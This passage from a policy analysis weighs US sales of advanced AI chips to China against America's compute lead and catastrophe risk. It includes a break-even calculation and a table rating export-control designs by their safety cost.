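Selling more chips also conflicts with what safety-minded supporters want from the controls. Selling China the three million H200s considered earlier would cut its relative gain from a halt by about two-thirds. But America would then end the year with 5.4 times China's installed computing power instead of 10.3 times, even if American buyers lost nothing. If computing power triples every year, as the world's stock did in 2025, America's lead would shrink from about 2.1 years to 1.5.

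The break-even test roughly shows when this trade-off is worthwhile. Suppose the extra sales halved the added war risk, from 1 percentage point to 0.5, and a war would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 points. The sales would then lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.025 points. If they also removed a quarter of the controls' safety benefit, they would be worthwhile only if that benefit was below 0.1 points. Supporters of the controls who expect America to use its lead well should therefore start with changes that barely reduce the lead, such as leaving mature chips uncontrolled and building packaging plants. Supporters who expect America to waste its lead have little reason to oppose the sales.

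The table compares each design with a strict ban on advanced chips and machines. It assumes that Beijing accepts whatever Washington offers, and omits N because none of the designs changes it much.

| Design | p | F | D | C | S | Cost in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban machines, sell the best chips | Up | Down | Down | Up | Up | High |
| Sell older chips, with a cap | Slightly up | Slightly down | Down | Up | Slightly up | Medium |
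| Rent out computing power | Slightly up | Slightly down | Down | Up | Up | Medium, with some oversight |
| Keep mature chips free | – | – | – | Up | Slightly up | Almost none |
| Set expiry dates or conditions | – | – | – | – | Up | Depends on what lapses |
| Hold back parts and service as a threat | Slightly up | – | Slightly up | Up | – | Small |
| Offer chips for verified limits on AI | Slightly up | Down | Down | Up | Up | A gain, if the checks work |
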